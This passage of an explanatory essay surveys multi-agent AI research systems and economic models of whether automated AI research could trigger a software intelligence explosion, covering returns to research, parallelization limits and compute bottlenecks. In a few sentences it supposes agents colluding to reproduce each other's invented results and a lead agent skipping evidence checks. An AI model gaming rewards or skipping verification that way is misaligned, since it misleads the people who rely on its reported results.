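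An expert scored the 25 top-ranked findings from each arrangement and rated the network's as newer and better. The network's top 25 had no duplicates, but almost half of the independent agents' findings overlapped substantially, so Liu and colleagues had to remove duplicates to get 25 different ones. One agent in the network extended another agent's finding about cell death in kidney cancer, and human researchers later independently published part of the same result.

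This is good evidence that research agents benefit from knowing what others have found. It doesn't show that review or reputation helped, because the network also had shared records and collaboration, and the records alone might have prevented the duplication. It also doesn't test grants, since every agent could investigate something in every round. Liu and colleagues caution that expert ratings are subjective and that laboratory experiments have not yet confirmed the findings.

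### Rewards after the work

The two designs closest to the society differ in when agents receive resources. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a competition between agents with different owners. The agents post their models, settings and results on a shared board. When one agent reproduces another's result, both receive a reward, so the original agent has a reason to describe its method clearly. Software would adjust the reward rule in response to what the agents do.

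MACC pays for results after agents have produced them, whereas the society pays for experiments before they begin. Paying afterwards means nobody has to predict which projects will succeed, but an agent with a good idea and no computing power can't start. An owner with two agents could also exploit this system fraudulently by having them reproduce each other's trivial or invented results. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion. They describe a design and the questions it could help answer, but report no experiment.

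*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawdLab, which focuses more on what happens inside a laboratory. Each agent has one of five roles. A scout searches the literature, an analyst runs analyses, a critic looks for faults, a synthesizer combines the results, and a lead agent directs the research. The software prevents a scout from doing an analyst's work. Any member can challenge a finished task, and the laboratory must resolve the challenge before it votes.

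Only the lead agent can start a vote, and it should first check the evidence with an outside tool, such as a program that verifies proofs. At least half of the active members must then vote for or against the result, and a majority decides. The outside check matters because copies of one model could easily agree on a mistake. A dishonest or careless lead agent could still skip the check, though the laboratory's public records might reveal this.

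Beach.science, a companion site to ClawdLab, lets agents from different laboratories exchange ideas. It had 52 agents and 924 hypotheses when Weidener and colleagues described it, or about 18 per agent. They plan to reward useful contributions with computing resources but haven't started yet. When they wrote, only the developers' own agents had used ClawdLab, and there were no data on how well it worked.

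### Running agents over whole fields

Gusev and Bernal Neira reached almost the opposite conclusion about structure. After spending months building tools to direct research agents, they decided that the tools mostly hindered the agents. Instead, they gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a subject, ranging from a single topic to a whole field, along with papers, software and an instruction to keep making progress. A fresh agent had to review every result, and people supplied no scientific ideas.

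Within a few weeks, the swarms produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of theory, including 22 complete drafts, as well as eight proposals for laboratory research. The computing would have cost more than $15,000 at normal prices, or roughly $300 per item. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking each item would take at least three working days, and that checking all 53 would take more than seven months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't yet know how many of the results are correct, new and useful.

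The success of these swarms is weak evidence against a society. The earlier tools made agents wait for human approval, but the society's laboratories don't need it between a call and its first reports. Gusev and Bernal Neira also chose the subjects and decided when agents should write papers instead of looking for new results. Two people could do the work of a funding agency for a few subjects, but they might not manage it for thousands.

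They expect AI developers to run agents over whole research fields and think this should happen in public. They would start with fields such as pure mathematics and optimisation, where computers can check the results, experiments need little equipment and correct results are unlikely to do harm. Some agents would look for errors while others produced results. Researchers could then use the output as a baseline and see what people can add.

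Sorting that output could take a lot of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which AI proposed solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Graders assessed 200 solutions and found that 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that experts check a random sample of the results AI reviewers accept, to find out how far to trust those reviewers. Suppose AI reviewers accept 10,000 results, and experts check 100 and find four wrong. The overall error rate is then probably between 2% and 10%. A sample of 100 would be about as informative for a million results, so experts don't need to check more as output grows. But the check doesn't identify the other wrong results, which would number about 400.

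Whether to select proposals before the work or sort results afterwards depends largely on the cost of an experiment. Suppose ten of 100 proposals would succeed, and a panel funds 20 that include six of those ten. The panel avoids 80 experiments but misses four discoveries. If each experiment costs $1 and a computer can check the results, it is better to run all 100. If each costs $100,000, the panel saves $8 million, which could pay for another 80 experiments.

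## How much could research speed up if AI researchers multiplied?

The agent laboratories that Asaria and colleagues set up first looked for more efficient ways to train language models. Research of this kind can increase the number of AI researchers available to continue it. If AI researchers halve the computing that each copy of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder that improvement is to find.

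### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table compares a field where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

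| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows down in the first field, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. In the second it speeds up, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if physical limits didn't slow progress first. Progress could still become very fast before it reached those limits. It would stay at a constant pace in a field where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

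The idea production function gives the same condition. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips C, research effort S equals C × A, where A is the efficiency of the software. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises when the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. It is about 0.63 in the first field in the table and 1.7 in the second.

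Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives an equivalent equation and points out that it describes growth in the number of workers, not in their intelligence. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought collected estimates of λ/β, based on past growth rates, for several kinds of software. Most came from the research organisation Epoch AI.

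| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are rough. The plausible range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also concerns the computing needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

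Forethought then adjusted for progress that these figures leave out, such as better prompting and new abilities, and estimated a return of roughly 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. The adjustments are mostly judgment, and the final range is consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

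In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a later analysis, which gives central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

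Researchers disagree about the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 each year, depending partly on model size and on which improvements are counted. If research inputs triple every year, as they assume, the return is about 0.4 (ln 1.5 / ln 3) at the low end and about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) at the high end. They use a factor of three for software progress, which gives a return of exactly 1.

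### The first jump and what follows

Research would speed up as soon as AI could do all of it, before the loop had time to take effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. As calculated earlier, a thousandfold expansion could multiply the pace of research by about 4 to 178, depending on λ.

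Forethought's guess is much closer to the lower figure. Forethought thinks software efficiency now doubles about every six months and suggests it might double every month or two, which is three to six times as fast. For a workforce a thousand times as large, this corresponds to a λ of only 0.16 to 0.26, so Forethought is already allowing for a lot of crowding or other shortages.

After the jump, progress can be very fast for a while even if it is slowing down. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days and the return to research is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days in Forethought's calculation, which ignores crowding. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. With a return of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

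Crowding slows the acceleration, but each doubling still takes less time than the last. With a return of 3 and no crowding, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity in 2.7 months. With the same return and a λ of 0.4, each doubling takes 83% as long, and the model reaches infinity in 5.9 months.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Their estimate depends on the size of the first jump and the distance to the limits of efficiency, as well as on the return to research.

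### Trammell's objection

All these calculations assume that adding enough researchers can speed up a field without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible.

His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The standard equation, however, implies that about two billion engineers could do it in ten minutes if 1,000 could do it in a year and λ is 0.75.

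Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods that let people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and recombine the results. A simulator of the factory would be one example, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. The scarcer input sets the limit:

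effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input. Parallelization technology had time to improve while their numbers grew slowly, but it might not keep up with an AI workforce that multiplies within months.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

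If the return to research is 1.4, for example, and there is no crowding, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.64 times as much work as the last. Suppose parallelization technology is already the scarcer input.

| Growth in parallelization technology per doubling of efficiency | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|
| 2 times (as fast as the number of AI researchers) | 18% shorter |
| 1.8 times | 9% shorter |
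| 1.64 times | Unchanged |
| 1.4 times | 17% longer |

The same return to research can therefore lead to acceleration or a slowdown. Trammell accepts that past growth rates are informative, because a return below 1 would rule out an explosion in his model too. But a return above 1 is not enough in his model to predict an explosion.

He also expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people, because copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate. This would raise the limit without removing it. If a laboratory could use a million AI researchers at first and their number doubled every month, it would reach a limit 100 times higher less than seven months later than it would reach the original one.

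The objection applies only to gains from adding researchers. Trammell notes that AI systems could also become more intelligent, and that developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than a human team's. Their thinking is much less varied now, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Steps that have to happen in order

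One cause of the limit is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Extra chips can run more experiments side by side, but they can't start a step before its inputs exist. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that puts a hard upper bound on the gain from parallel work. If a fraction f of the time goes on steps that can't run in parallel, N workers speed up the whole by

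1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

If a fraction f of the time research takes cannot be shortened, adding researchers can never speed it up by more than a factor of 1/f. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose each new generation of models takes four months, three of them for a training run that nobody can shorten. Unlimited researchers could eliminate the fourth month, but generations would arrive only a third more often.

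Forethought anticipated this objection and argued that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, for instance, they could finish a run three times as fast and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took three months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, all the later runs would add six months in total. Researchers might also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch.

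In Ord's analysis, progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. He expects very rapid acceleration to end once that time can't fall any further. Progress could in principle still be faster than exponential, but it would be finite at every date. For example, if every generation took a week and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain after four weeks would be 1,024-fold.

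### Does past progress already include the limit?

The paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson and Eth co-wrote, treats research that is hard to divide as one cause of diminishing returns, alongside duplication. On this view, λ already covers the difficulty of dividing research, so estimates of the return to research include it. That is a good reply to Trammell if work becomes harder to divide at a steady rate as the workforce grows, but not if there is a ceiling that past workforces were too small to reach.

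I think Trammell is right that some ceiling exists at any given moment, but no one knows how high it is. AI systems could also work on raising it by developing better coordination tools. The outcome would then depend on how quickly they succeed, and that research may itself be hard to divide.

Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed period on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. If 100 agents made more progress in a week than ten did, but 1,000 made no more than 100, the ceiling on the number of useful agents would be around 100. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that ceiling can rise. Fixing the period matters because progress on a problem also slows as the best ideas run out, even for a single agent.

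Existing experiments don't separate the two effects well. The evaluation organisation METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model as it spent more on them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, and they may have run out of ideas they could find. The team experiments described earlier varied the number of agents, but used at most 32, far fewer than the populations in this dispute.

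### Tasks that AI can't do

If AI does only part of the research, the remaining human work can limit overall progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

A formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how the share and the bottlenecks interact. Even if AI performed its tasks in unlimited quantity, research effort could rise to at most

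(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

times its level without AI. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task makes up for another. The human researchers all move to the tasks that AI can't do.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Maximum if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 366 times |
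| 99% | 100 times | 464 times | about 134,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 is for AI-written code and the human work that follows it, so it may not apply to AI research. If AI does 90% of the tasks, research effort could increase up to 366-fold with a value of 0.61, but only up to 22-fold with 0.25.

The same problem can arise within AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each part takes half the computing, making that one ten times as efficient reduces the total by 45%. However much more it improves, the total can't fall below half of what it was originally. They expect such imbalances to produce spurts of progress that later stall.

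### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli also distinguishes two kinds of AI progress that the standard model combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform, while capability is the share of tasks it can perform. In the standard model, enough first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

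Progress in efficiency or capability alone eventually stalls. If only efficiency improves, more copies of the AI can run, but they all do the same kinds of work while people struggle with the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, leaving less for each. Tadepalli shows that the returns to research on efficiency and on capability must each be above 1 for AI research to keep accelerating with fixed chips and human staff. This doesn't require full automation, provided the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

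| | Central estimate of the return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from their ranges of uncertainty. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely bottleneck. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

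The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and for experiments, either of which could prevent an explosion, so the 49% shouldn't be read as the probability of one. The capability estimate depends on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, and on an assumption about how common very long tasks are. If AI research includes more long tasks than assumed, capability may be a tighter limit than it appears.

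### Computing for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to the final training runs of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

More efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If an experiment needs a tenth as much as before, the same chips can run ten times as many. But this helps only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose a useful test must always use at least 1% of the effective computing behind the latest model. If the latest model uses all the gains in efficiency, the effective computing needed for each test grows as fast as efficiency does, so a fixed set of chips can't run more tests.

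Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in this way, but they don't know whether that is the case. Forethought is more optimistic, partly because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. More careful AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments on bugs and poor designs. However, predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work at that scale.

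Some algorithms may bring gains only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which

AI capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 100 adds nothing. Past algorithmic progress has favoured large models, so much of it might have been worth little if computing had stayed fixed. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected more computing every year, and with fixed chips they might look for different ones.

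### Feedback through chips and money

An explosion could also involve hardware, if AI helps design better chips or earns money that pays for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop through chip technology and 80% for the loop through chip production. These figures are judgments rather than measured probabilities. The hardware loops are slower, since chip factories take years to build.

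Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between research fields with feedback through the economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

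That claim is weaker than it may seem, because the simulation starts from complete automation of software research. Under the model's assumptions, modest automation elsewhere could then be enough, but the simulation provides little evidence about how soon AI could do all software research or whether a very large AI workforce could be coordinated.

### Is the present loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that progress would accelerate in this way only if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

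Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, that would double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again if the return to research is 1.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero, while Anthropic's staff more recently reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only 48%, so progress would slow without more people and chips.

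Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

Their conclusion also depends on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months. I think the evidence favours their view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though not by a wide margin.

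### Which parameter each dispute depends on

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study what happens after AI has taken over software research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present. The rest of the disagreement depends on quantities that researchers could in principle measure.

| Dispute | Deciding parameter | Useful evidence |
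|---|---|---|
| Would a fully automated software loop accelerate? | Return to research, λ/β | Efficiency gains in recent models, and spending on staff, experiments and AI workers |
| How large would the first jump be? | λ for very large workforces | Progress over a fixed period with many more researchers |
| Could laboratories use millions of AI researchers? | Growth of parallelization technology relative to their number | Trammell's experiment, repeated with better coordination tools |
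| Would human tasks hold research back? | Share of tasks AI can't do, and σ | Records of which tasks still need people, and how long other work waits for them |
| Would fixed chips hold research back? | How fast useful experiments must grow | Random changes to teams' staff and computing budgets |
| Is the loop already self-sustaining? | Research gain per point of AI capability | Trials that give similar researchers older or newer models |

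Because random changes to budgets would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies start by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon bring little benefit.
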